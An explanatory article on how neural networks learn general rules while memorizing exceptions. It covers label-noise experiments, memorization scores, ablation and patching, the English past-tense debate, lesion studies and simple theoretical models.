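# How neural networks learn a rule and memorize its exceptions

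## What are a rule, an exception and a memorized example?

A neural network is a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following written instructions. Trained on enough photographs, verbs or sums, it usually learns patterns that hold for most of them and apply to new cases. It can also give the expected answer for individual training examples that break those patterns. The same set of numbers produces both kinds of answer, and researchers disagree about whether the exceptions are stored in a separate part of it.

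A small digit classifier can learn a rule and memorize exceptions to it at the same time. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Before training, they gave 20% of the training images, about 12,000, a randomly chosen wrong label. After 200 passes through the data, the networks returned the assigned wrong label for 97.9% of those images, averaged over ten runs. They also classified 85.5% of the new images in the test set correctly. For example, the networks usually classified a 7 as a 3 if it had been labeled 3 in training, but they still recognized most new 7s. Memorizing the wrong labels reduced test accuracy, which had been 97.3% around the sixth pass, before the networks had fitted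 many of those labels.

The rule here is the relation between the shape on the page and the digit. More generally, a rule is a regularity that fits most training examples and gives correct answers on new ones. An exception is a training example whose correct output does not follow from the rule. "Correct" means whatever the training set gives, so the correct output for the altered 7 is 3. A mislabeled example is an exception that an experimenter makes by replacing a true label with a wrong one, and a set of these is called label noise. A memorized example is one that the network gets right only because that example was in its training set.

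### Layers, neurons, weights

The digit network takes in the 784 brightness values of a 28 by 28 image and passes them through two layers of 512 neurons each to ten outputs, one per digit. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The digit with the largest output is the network's answer. The network has 669,706 adjustable numbers, or parameters, nearly all of them weights. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for photographs, small filters slide across the image, and "neuron" will mean one channel, the whole map that a single filter produces.

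The weights start out random. Each training step runs a batch of images through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the given labels. Gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Nothing in this procedure marks a label as wrong or requires the network to store the rule and its exceptions in different places, though it may end up doing so.

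### Fitting labels that follow no rule

The modern discussion starts with Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained standard image networks without changing the training settings. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, about the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, and 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

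The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with regularization, the family of techniques that discourage complicated fits. This result contradicts what many people had assumed, that networks generalize because their design or regularization stops them from fitting arbitrary data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from it that these networks generalize well on natural data although they do not form a simple class of models, even in an effective sense.

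Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labeling of n examples with d input numbers each. For MNIST, that is 120,784 parameters, less than a fifth of the number in the digit network. The comparison is rough because the proof uses a specially built network and shows only that suitable weights exist. Still, it illustrates what researchers mean by an over-parameterized network, which has more than enough parameters to fit every training example, including the exceptions.

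Wholly random labels leave no rule to learn, so a less famous experiment from the same work is more relevant to how rule learning and memorization coexist. Zhang and colleagues corrupted varying fractions of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, but test error rose steadily with the noise instead of jumping to chance, so they were still learning whatever regularity remained.

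### Three kinds of exception

Mislabeled examples have the wrong label. Irregular examples have the right label but break the rule, as when the past tense of "go" is "went" even though "kiss" and "kick" become "kissed" and "kicked". Atypical examples also have the right label, but they are so rare or odd that a network would not learn it from the other training examples. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an iron throne in a class of ordinary chairs, and the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of a penguin among birds.

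The boundaries between these categories aren't sharp. "Sing–sang" and "ring–rang" break the main rule but share a small rule of their own. Label noise can also have a pattern that a network can learn, so an experimenter who wants real exceptions has to use noise without one. When Baygorrea and Gomes labeled 40% of the images of each digit as the next digit up, the networks returned the altered label on 21% of those images after one epoch. Almost all of that (19 points) came from a general tendency to answer one digit too high, whether or not an image's label had been altered. This tendency is a second, competing regularity rather than memorization. In another condition, every image received a wrong digit, and test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below guessing, because a network can learn to give any answer but the true digit.

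Jiang and colleagues placed all examples on one scale, the consistency score, which is the probability that networks trained without an example still give its label, averaged over training sets of different sizes. They estimated it by training 2,000 networks at each of several sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. Ordinary examples score near 1. The lowest-scoring examples included mislabeled pictures, ambiguous ones, and atypical ones such as a burning forest or a fallen bottle. Networks did worse than chance on some of these even when trained on 90% of the data, and more data made networks more likely to mislabel the ambiguous ones. Children similarly begin to say "goed" after hearing more English. Someone has to look at a low-scoring picture to tell which kind of exception it is, because the score doesn't distinguish between them.

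### Measuring memorization

The standard definition comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Take a training procedure *A*, a training set *S*, and an example *i* with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. The memorization score is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is the probability that a network *h* trained on the whole set predicts the example's label. The second is the same probability when that example is left out of training. Both are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose networks trained with a certain odd picture get it right with probability 0.98, and networks trained without it with probability 0.05. The score is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, so the picture counts as memorized under any sensible threshold, such as the 0.5 Feldman offers as an example. A plain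 picture with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 scores only 0.02, because networks usually get it right even without training on it.

The score can miss memorized examples that appear more than once. If the training set holds two copies of the same odd picture, removing one changes little because the other remains. Both copies therefore score low, even though the network would fail on the picture if it had trained on neither.

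The memorization score also takes a lot of computation to measure. Measuring it to within 0.1 for each of 50,000 examples takes on the order of five million training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of the data. Each example was in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from that of about 1,200, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on the example estimates its score. The same 4,000 networks therefore give estimates for all the examples. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, 18,099 examples scored above 0.25. The accuracy of the networks trained without an example is in effect its consistency score, so for an example that the network fits, memorization is roughly one minus consistency.

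### Why a good learner would memorize

Feldman introduced the definition to support an argument about the long tail. A class such as "bird" consists of many subpopulations (species, poses, backgrounds), a few of them common and very many rare. A training set of n examples will contain many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation. Memorizing a singleton's label is useful if its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the data, because more members will probably appear later, but it is useless if the singleton is a one-off outlier. No procedure can tell these cases apart from one sample, so a learner has to memorize both kinds to benefit from the useful ones.

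In Feldman's model, every singleton that the network fails to fit adds a fixed amount to the expected error. In one of his examples, 50,000 samples are drawn from 50,000 items whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the samples are singletons. The best possible procedure has an error of about 15%, and one that fits the singletons poorly has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

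Feldman and Zhang looked for this effect in real data by searching for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class, where networks recognized the test image noticeably more often if the training image was present. On CIFAR-100 the pairs involved 964 training images. Removing these lowered test accuracy by 2.46 points, about as much as removing 11,000 images at random. This is good evidence that some memorization is useful, though the strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from one series, which makes the effect look larger. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the proofs that memorization is necessary extend to more typical datasets. By contrast, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing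 rare items also helps a network with new combinations of them.

### Mislabeled examples as a cheap substitute

Most experiments on where memorization happens skip the leave-one-out score. Maini, Mozer and colleagues explain in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) that the score takes too much computation, and that a network can hardly output a random wrong label without having memorized it. With such labels, one training run is enough to identify memorized examples. The experimenter also knows the true label, which is the one the rule would give. This is very useful when an intervention changes the network's output.

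Mislabeled examples are an imperfect substitute for atypical ones. Random relabeling mostly affects ordinary images with many correctly labeled neighbors. To fit one of these mislabeled images, a network has to go against strong evidence from the image's neighbors, while an atypical image may have no close neighbors. Feldman's argument gives no reason to memorize mislabeled ordinary images, and he notes that doing so can do harm. Networks may well handle the two kinds of example differently, and Maini and colleagues repeated several of their tests on atypical images with consistency scores below 0.5.

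Counting how many wrong training labels a network returns can overstate memorization, since the network can match some of them by luck. Baygorrea and Gomes propose a measure from information theory instead. It is the amount of information the network's prediction provides about an image's training label, given the image's true class, divided by the maximum possible, so it ranges from 0 to 1. At the end of training it was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training images, and 0.03 or less on test images with newly drawn wrong labels that no network had seen. When all training labels were wrong, simple counting already gave 10 to 12% after one epoch, while the new measure gave about 0.003 or less. In most conditions the two measures rose together so closely that it hardly matters which one is used. The tests cover one small architecture, two small datasets and artificial noise, and the measure gives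 the amount of memorization but not its location.

### Switching parts off and swapping them

To find a location, researchers intervene on the network. Ablation means switching off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, to see what the network loses. Activation patching means replacing a component's output in one run with its output from another run, or from another model, to see what that component carries. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates patching with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". While the model processes the Colosseum sentence, researchers replace one layer's output at one word with the same layer's output at the corresponding word in the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the answer moves toward "Paris", the copied output carried the information about the landmark.

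Ablation is less precise than patching because it removes everything a component contributes, including what is irrelevant to the question. Patching changes only what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. Copying outputs from a run that shows the behavior into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, whereas copying in the other direction tests whether the outputs being replaced were necessary.

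Showing that a component is necessary for an answer doesn't show that it is sufficient, or vice versa. If the answer needs components A and B together, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If either A or B is enough alone, each is sufficient, and disabling only one doesn't change the answer. Real networks contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution.

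### Four meanings of "stored separately"

The phrase can stand for at least four claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a small set of components is necessary for the exception. Ablation tests this by switching the set off and checking whether the network stops giving the trained label. Enough damage will change any answer, so the experimenter also has to measure, as a baseline, how much damage it takes to change the answer on an ordinary example. If the network still gives the trained label, that may only be because other components serve as a backup.

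A stronger claim is that removing the set leaves everything else intact. The ten outputs of the digit network are necessary for every exception it has memorized, but they are not a store of exceptions, because they are also necessary for every other answer. Evidence for the stronger claim has to include accuracy after the ablation on ordinary training images, on new images and on the other exceptions. With a mislabeled example, one can also check whether the network now gives the true label, as it should if the rule was intact.

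Another claim is that transplanting the set of components carries the exception along. Testing this takes a second network that was not trained on the exception, such as a twin trained on the same images with their true labels. If the twin begins to return the wrong label when it receives the components' outputs, those outputs were sufficient to produce it, but the exception may be stored elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a late component already receives the results of all the earlier ones, so patching it alone can restore a behavior that also depends on them. In the extreme case, copying the final outputs transplants all of the network's behavior.

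The last claim is that training can force such a set to exist. Maini and colleagues tried this by reserving certain neurons for individual examples during training and switching them off afterwards. Confinement means storing exceptions in components chosen beforehand, while localization means searching an already trained network for such components. The evidence for confinement is a network trained for this purpose that loses its exceptions but keeps the rule when the reserved components are switched off. Success would help anyone who wants to delete exceptions, but it would not show where an ordinarily trained network keeps them.

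## Do irregular words need a mechanism of their own?

Nearly all English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", and even children extend the pattern to verbs they have never heard, turning "wug" into "wugged". Fewer than 200 verbs are irregular, and speakers learn those too. Linguists and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether one mechanism can produce both kinds of past tense or whether irregular verbs need a memory of their own. Their debate began decades before anyone tested for separate storage using mislabeled images.

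### One network for every verb

David Rumelhart and James McClelland argued for one mechanism in 1986, with a network that turned verb stems into past tenses. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) describes the network in modern terms. Because words differ in length but the network had a fixed number of inputs, Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds, counting the word's edges as sounds, so that "cat" becomes edge-c-a, c-a-t and a-t-edge. They then broke these into triples of phonetic features, such as a vowel followed by two consonants of certain types. Each input unit stood for one feature triple and was on if the word contained it.

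A single layer of weights connected these inputs to a matching set of output units. Each output unit switched on if its weighted inputs added up to more than a threshold. Training changed the weights whenever an output unit was wrong. To turn the output features back into a word, Rumelhart and McClelland listed likely candidates by hand (for example, "break", "broke", "brake" and "braked") and picked the one that matched best.

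Nothing in the network marked a verb as irregular. It used the same weights for all 506 verbs in the data, 98 of which were irregular. Training on each regular verb strengthened the connections from common sound features to the "-ed" ending. The network produced an irregular form only when the connections from that verb's less common features outweighed these. Otherwise it over-regularized, producing forms like "comed" or "goed".

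Many accounts describe children learning the past tense in a U-shaped course, in which a child first says "came", then "comed" while learning the general pattern, and finally "came" again. Rumelhart and McClelland reported the same sequence in their neural network, and took it as a sign that a learner could behave as if it had a rule without storing one separately.

### A rule plus a memory

In a long 1988 rebuttal, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince estimated that the network ranked the right past tense highest for only about 67% of English verbs. Some of its errors were also unlike human ones. It blended the two patterns ("ated" for "ate") and treated regular verbs as irregular ("pang" for "pinged"), whereas children mostly make the mistake of treating irregular verbs as regular.

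Pinker and Prince also criticized the network for coding words as sets of sound triples. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same triples, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, so the network coded them as if they were unrelated. The U-shaped learning also had a simpler explanation, which was that training started with a few common, mostly irregular verbs and then added many regular ones at once. Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the mix of verbs children hear doesn't shift like this.

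Their alternative has two routes. A rule adds "-ed" to any verb, whatever it sounds like, and a memory holds the irregular forms. If the memory supplies a form, the speaker uses it, and otherwise the rule applies. This can explain over-regularization, since a child who fails to retrieve "came" falls back on the rule and says "comed". In later versions the memory also works by similarity, which accounts for families such as "cling–clung" and "fling–flung".

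The two positions are hard to tell apart because, as Kirov and Cotterell note, looking up an irregular form can be recast as applying a rule that covers only one word. You can't tell from a list of past tenses, however long, whether a speaker or a network is looking up forms or applying such rules. Pinker and Prince also made a more testable claim, that the failures came from the central features of neural networks and would recur in any of them.

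### What modern networks changed

That claim has not held up. Kirov and Cotterell trained a recurrent network that reads a verb and produces its past tense, one sound at a time. They used a set of 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept 10% for the final test. Each verb appeared once, however common it is in speech. After 100 passes through the training data, the network gave the right past tense for 99.9% of the regular verbs it had trained on and 97.6% of the irregular ones. On verbs it had not seen, it was right for 98.9% of the regular ones and 28.6% of the irregular ones. For comparison, they trained the Minimal Generalization Learner, a program that builds weighted rules from examples. It got every unseen regular verb right but never ranked an irregular form first, even for verbs in its training data.

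The low score on unseen irregular verbs is expected, since a person who had never seen "throw" would also say "throwed". The gap between trained and unseen verbs, which is 69 points for irregular verbs and 1 point for regular ones, gives a rough estimate of the average memorization score. It is only rough because the trained and unseen verbs are different words. Still, the network had clearly memorized most irregular verbs individually and hardly needed to memorize the regular ones.

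The errors were also closer to human ones. Every mistake on an irregular verb was an over-regularization, and there were no blends. Mistakes on unseen regular verbs were mostly slips in a vowel, such as "drooled" for "drawled". The unseen irregulars that the network got right included "retold" and "withdrew", whose base verbs it had trained on, and "slung", which resembles "clung" and "flung".

Kirov and Cotterell kept the training data the same throughout and did not see the overall U-shaped course, but individual verbs did swing back and forth. The network produced "misleaded" after 8 passes, "misled" after 19, "misleaded" again after 24, and settled on "misled" only after 41. Such swings would be expected if the rule and the exception compete for the same weights, but also if a separate memory is still unreliable, so they don't decide between the two accounts.

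Later work has mostly disputed whether these networks are good models of people. In *How do we get there?*, Ma and Gao (2022) summarize two replies. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) found that the network's answers for made-up verbs matched human answers only weakly, especially for irregular forms. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020) found that recurrent networks overuse the most frequent German plural.

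German matters here because in English the rule is also the majority pattern, so a network that has learned to do whatever most verbs do looks just like one that has learned the rule. German has several plural endings, and speakers use more than one of them for new words. In *Falling Through the Gaps*, Beser (2021) trained recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on German nouns. Both did best on "-(e)n", which 48% of nouns take, with an accuracy of at least 0.90 out of 1. On "-s", which only 4% take, they scored about 0.3.

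Beser also tested both networks on 63 Russian verbs that have no accepted first-person singular in the present tense. Russian speakers hesitate to say "I vacuum", for instance, although the pattern of other verbs suggests a form. Both networks produced forms for these verbs. The test is somewhat unfair because the networks could not leave an answer blank, but it shows a kind of exception that they did not learn.

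Results on English verbs have been fairly consistent across architectures:

| System | Unseen regular verbs | Unseen irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule learner (Kirov and Cotterell) | 100% | 0% |
| Recurrent network (Kirov and Cotterell) | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| Recurrent network (Beser) | 80.2% (all verbs) | 18.5% |
| Transformer (Beser) | 94.0% (all verbs) | 7.4% |
| Transformers (Ma and Gao) | 93–99.7% | 0–22% |

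The irregular percentages rest on very few verbs (Ma and Gao tested 20), so small differences between them mean little.

Ma and Gao also varied the mix of training verbs. When the mix included nearly all the regular verbs, a basic transformer got 97% of unseen regulars and 2% of unseen irregulars right. When each pass through the data contained equal numbers of both, it got 72.7% of the regulars and 23% of the irregulars right. With 48 regular verbs and 129 irregular ones per pass, it got 58.7% and 32%. The model's tendency to add "-ed" therefore depended heavily on how many different training verbs took it.

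In another version, the network had to output the label "regular" or "irregular" before the past tense. Across all the models, about 90% of errors on irregular verbs came from treating the verb as regular. When Ma and Gao forced the correct label, one model's accuracy on unseen irregulars rose from 10% to 54%. They conclude that transformers have some abstract representation of regularity, which goes a little far because the training data supplied the label. The result shows that a network trained with these labels can use them to switch between two patterns, but a network trained without them may have no such switch.

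These results establish what a single trained network can do, but not whether it uses one mechanism to do it. Kirov and Cotterell say they can't tell whether their network contains two separable paths, because its internal computations remain opaque.

### The argument from damage

Pinker and Prince's side also had evidence from people with brain damage or disease. Ullman and colleagues reported in 1997 that patients with Alzheimer's disease had more trouble with irregular verbs, while patients with Parkinson's disease had more trouble with regular and made-up ones. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite deficits a double dissociation. Other researchers have questioned the findings, but the form of the argument matters more here, because researchers reason the same way when they disable parts of a neural network.

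The argument for two modules, one for regular verbs and one for irregular verbs, is based on two kinds of damage. Damage A impairs irregular verbs and leaves regular verbs mostly intact. A single mechanism could produce this result if irregular verbs are simply harder, because any damage would then affect them first. But damage B impairs regular verbs and leaves irregular verbs mostly intact. Difficulty alone can't explain both results, since irregular verbs can't be both harder and easier than regular ones. The proposed explanation is that A and B each damage a different module.

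The last step also assumes that a single system can't break down in two opposite ways. Several researchers tested this assumption by damaging networks that had no such modules. In 1995, David Plaut tested it on reading instead of verbs, with a network that worked out a written word's meaning and then its pronunciation. One set of connections helped to "clean up" a rough first guess at the meaning. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning mainly impaired abstract words, whereas severe damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words. The network had no module for either kind of word, but it represented concrete words with more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the clean-up.

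Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg applied the idea to the past tense in 1999. Their network linked the sounds of verbs with their meanings. Damaging the representation of meaning mostly affected irregular verbs, and damaging the representation of sound mostly affected made-up verbs. To say "took", it helps to know which word "take" is, but a made-up verb has no meaning, so its past tense has to come from its sound. The network's parts specialized in sound and meaning, and both helped produce regular and irregular verbs.

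Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett showed that chance can also produce a double dissociation. They randomly damaged a single network for English inflection many times. Each lesion has a slightly different effect, so some hurt regular forms more and others hurt irregular forms more. Someone who saw only the most extreme cases would find a double dissociation. This is a particular worry in neuropsychology, which often relies on a few striking patients.

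These simulations show that a double dissociation can occur without a module for exceptions, though the brain or a particular network may still have one.

The same lesson applies to ablation, the switching off of components. A researcher who searches through thousands of sets of neurons may, by chance alone, find one whose removal destroys the exceptions and another whose removal destroys the rule. Comparing these with random sets of the same size shows how extreme their effects are, and testing them on exceptions not used in the search shows whether the effects are real. Even a reliable effect may come from something that is only correlated with being an exception. For instance, a network may use fine visual detail to recall the wrong label of a mislabeled image. Removing the neurons that carry fine detail would then erase many wrong labels, even though those neurons store no labels.

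A big advantage of network experiments over patient studies is that a researcher can apply thousands of lesions to identical copies of the same network and report the whole distribution of results.

### Exceptions that no example states

Every irregular verb in these experiments came with an example that gave the right form, but some exceptions have no such example. Most English sentences like "The meeting lasted one hour" can be made passive, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is wrong. Learners can't conclude this just from never having heard the passive of "last", because they accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which they have probably never heard either.

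Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, recruited 84 people to rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs. For each verb they measured the passive drop, which is how much lower the passive sentence scores than the active one. They then calculated the same drop for versions of GPT-2, an early language model, from the probability it gave each sentence. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for models trained on 100 million words, about as much language as a person encounters by adolescence. The drop was especially large for "lasted", "cost" and "resembled" in both people and these models.

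To find out what the models had learned this from, Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, changed the training text and trained new models on it. They tested the hypothesis that learners notice when a verb is common in the active but rare in the passive. In the original text, "drop" appeared in 3,279 active sentences and 1,146 passive ones, and "last" in 723 and 4. Leong and Linzen deleted all but 18 of the passive sentences with "drop", along with a few active ones, so that the two verbs had the same ratio of active to passive sentences. They did this for 12 pairs of verbs and trained five models on each altered text. The altered verb's passive drop rose every time, by 2 to 4 points on the models' scale, and other verbs showed no significant change. In most cases, though, the altered verb still did better in the passive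 than the verb it had been matched to, so frequency is one cause but not the only one.

Another hypothesis is that meaning matters, because the passive suits verbs whose object undergoes a change, as a cup does when someone drops it. To test this, Leong and Linzen put verbs like "cost" into active sentences taken from verbs like "drop", and removed an equal number of the active sentences in which verbs like "cost" originally appeared. The passive drop shrank for "cost" and "resemble" but not consistently for "last".

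In a final experiment, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the training text, only in active sentences. The more often the verb appeared, the lower the models scored its passive. The effect of meaning was small and barely significant (p = 0.049). It was also the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, since the passive's score dropped more when the verb appeared in sentences about affected objects, yet Leong and Linzen count the result as support. The evidence for frequency is therefore much stronger than for meaning.

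These exceptions are hard to explain as items in a memorized list. No single training sentence shows that "last" has no passive, so there is no one example to memorize. The models learned the restriction gradually from many sentences that use the verb in other ways. These experiments measured only the models' output, so it is unknown where the models store the restriction.

### Rules or analogies?

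The rule-plus-memory account assumes that regular forms come from a rule, but they could also come from analogy with remembered words. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) tested this by examining how the language model GPT-J, whose training text is public, turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" ("availability"), and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"). Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between the two.

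Hofmann and colleagues fitted two simpler programs to words from GPT-J's training text. One was the rule learner that Kirov and Cotterell had used, and the other picks the ending found on the most similar stored words. They then gave all three systems 200 made-up adjectives. For "-able" and "-ish" words, the two programs made identical predictions and matched GPT-J equally well, so regular words can't be used to tell whether GPT-J follows a rule or an analogy. For the variable words, those ending in "-ive" and "-ous", the best analogy program counted every occurrence of a word, giving frequent words more influence. It agreed with GPT-J on 68.8% of "-ive" words and 70.3% of "-ous" words, while the better rule program for each group agreed on 66.2% and 65.7%.

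The two programs disagreed on the made-up word "pepulative". The rule program chose "-ity", the usual ending after "-tive". GPT-J preferred "-ness", and so did the analogy program, because of similar words such as "manipulativeness", which appears 1,544 times in the training text, while "manipulativity" appears 26 times.

GPT-J's preferences also depended on how often particular words had appeared, even for regular adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues argue that this rules out a rule for those as well, since a rule should apply equally to rare and common words, and they say their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J uses rules here. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that the variable words are unlikely to follow simple rules of the kind the rule learner builds. For "-ive" words, the analogy program's lead over the best rule program was not statistically significant, and the analogy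 program itself disagreed with GPT-J on about three words in ten. A model could also apply a rule and be more confident about words it has seen often.

### Changing the weights for German articles

The experiments on verbs, passives and adjectives looked only at behavior, though some of them altered the training data. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, intervened on the weights themselves. They studied the German words for "the", which depend on the gender of the noun and its case, that is, its role in the sentence:

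| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German article "der" fills several cells in the table of genders and cases, which makes it possible to test how a model chooses it. If the model first works out gender and case and then picks the article, it should be possible to change one cell without affecting unrelated cells that also contain "der". If it has instead learned associations between "der" and various contexts, changing one cell should also affect the others.

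Drechsel and colleagues hid the article in sentences from German Wikipedia. For each sentence they computed how the weights would have to change to make the correct article more likely, did the same for a wrong article, and took the difference. They trained a small second network to compress such weight changes into a single number and to expand that number into a change for the whole model. For sentences from all the other cells, the training target was no change, which discouraged spillover. They then applied the learned changes to six language models, at a strength that kept at least 99% of each model's general performance.

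The changes still spilled over into other genders and cases. In one German model, a change learned from the feminine genitive and accusative, which pushes "der" toward "die", raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in feminine genitive sentences, as intended. It also raised the probability by 0.66 points in masculine nominative sentences, which share neither gender nor case with the target, but by only 0.18 points in sentences without articles. Other changes followed the grammar more closely, so the overall results were mixed.

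Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that each learned change affected most. Among changes that swapped the same two articles, the most similar pair shared 75% to 90% of these weights, averaged over the six models. In a control group whose cells had different articles, the figure was 39%.

They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations and that a strictly rule-based account is unlikely. The evidence for spillover is good, but it has another possible explanation. Even a model that worked out gender and case perfectly would still have to produce the word "die", and it might use the same weights to do so in every cell. Changing those weights would cause spillover, which would then be weak evidence about how the model works out gender and case. The effects were also small, usually below one percentage point, and the largest model, with about 3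 billion parameters, did not show the clearest form of spillover.

"Memorized" also has a looser meaning here than in the memorization score. Drechsel and colleagues use it for associations between an article and its typical contexts, which many sentences support, rather than for single examples. The article table has no irregular entries like "go–went", so their study bears on whether the rule is one mechanism but not on where a network would store exceptions.

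## How can one network fit both a rule and its exceptions?

The digit classifiers that memorized their wrong labels became only about 12 percentage points less accurate on new digits. Every training example changes the same weights, so learning a wrong answer for one image could have spoiled the answers for many others. Theorists have used models simple enough to solve on paper to study how a network can memorize exceptions and still learn the rule.

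### A worked example with 100 labels

Kernel regression makes predictions by comparing inputs. It uses a kernel, which is a function $K$ that gives the similarity of any two inputs, and it assigns a coefficient $a_i$ to each training input $x_i$. The prediction for an input $x$ is

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i K(x,x_i),$$

so training inputs that resemble $x$ count for more. Fitting the data means choosing coefficients that make the predictions match the training labels.

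As an invented example, suppose that 99 of 100 training inputs have the label +1 and one, the exception, has the label −1. The rule is to answer +1. Suppose also that any two different inputs have a similarity of 1, and that each input has an extra similarity of 1 with itself, for a total of 2.

Let $S$ be the sum of all the coefficients. The prediction for training input $i$ is $S + a_i$, because every coefficient counts once and $a_i$ counts a second time. The prediction has to equal the label $y_i$, so $a_i = y_i - S$. The labels add up to 98, so adding up this equation over all 100 inputs gives $S = 98 - 100S$, or $S = 98/101 \approx 0.970$.

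A new input has a similarity of 1 to every training input and no extra term, so its prediction is 0.970, close to the rule's answer of +1. For the exception, the part that all inputs share still contributes +0.970, but the exception's own term adds −1.970, so the total is −1, which matches its label. The exception is therefore stored as a correction added to the rule's output, and deleting that term would restore the rule's answer.

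The exception slightly weakens the prediction for new inputs, which would be 99/100, or 0.990, if the exception were left out of training. With 20 exceptions among the 100 labels, the prediction would be 60/101, or 0.594, which is still on the correct side of zero. With 50 exceptions, no rule would be left and the prediction would be zero.

The same solution can also be written as weights on one shared feature, which is present in every input, and 100 private features, each present in only one training input. The shared feature gets a weight of 0.970, each ordinary example's private feature gets 0.030, and the exception's gets −1.970. A learner could also fit all 100 labels using only the private features, but the squares of its weights would add up to 100, compared with 4.9 for the solution above. Kernel regression always picks the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, so it uses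 the shared feature for what the examples have in common and the private features for the rest.

This example shows only that a learner can fit an exception perfectly without losing the rule. It can't show that trained networks store exceptions separately, because the kernel had a separate place for every example from the start.

### Smooth predictions with spikes

The private term is also unrealistically narrow. A copy of the exception with one pixel changed would be treated as a new input and get +0.970. In most kernels, similarity fades gradually with distance, so a correction also affects the exception's neighbors. It does less harm when it spreads less. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, describes such predictors as the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise without helping or harming predictions elsewhere.

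Benign overfitting occurs when a learner fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts new cases almost as well as possible. *Mind the spikes* (2023) proves that if the number of input dimensions stays fixed as the data grow, only predictors with large enough derivatives can do this, so their output changes very steeply around the training points. Kernels that are smooth apart from a sharp spike achieve benign overfitting. The result extends to very wide neural networks, which in experiments overfit data with few dimensions and still generalized well.

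### The Rules-and-Facts model

The rule in the worked example was trivial, but in the Rules-and-Facts model, introduced by Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová in 2026, a learner has to discover the rule while also memorizing exceptions. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A "teacher" with fixed, hidden weights multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and gives the label +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the training labels comes from this teacher. The remaining fraction $\varepsilon$, the "facts", is set by coin flips. The facts serve as exceptions, although half of them match the teacher's label by chance.

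The model has two measures of error. The generalization error is the fraction of new inputs for which the learner's label differs from the teacher's. The memorization error is the fraction of randomly labeled training examples for which the learner does not return the given label. Guessing gives 50% on both. A learner that labeled every input using only the teacher's exact weights would have a generalization error of 0% but a memorization error of 50%.

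Farné and colleagues calculated both errors for very large $n$ (the number of training examples) and $d$, with the ratio $\alpha = n/d$ held fixed. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually accurate but does not give a full proof. Simulations with $d = 3{,}000$ agreed well with the calculations.

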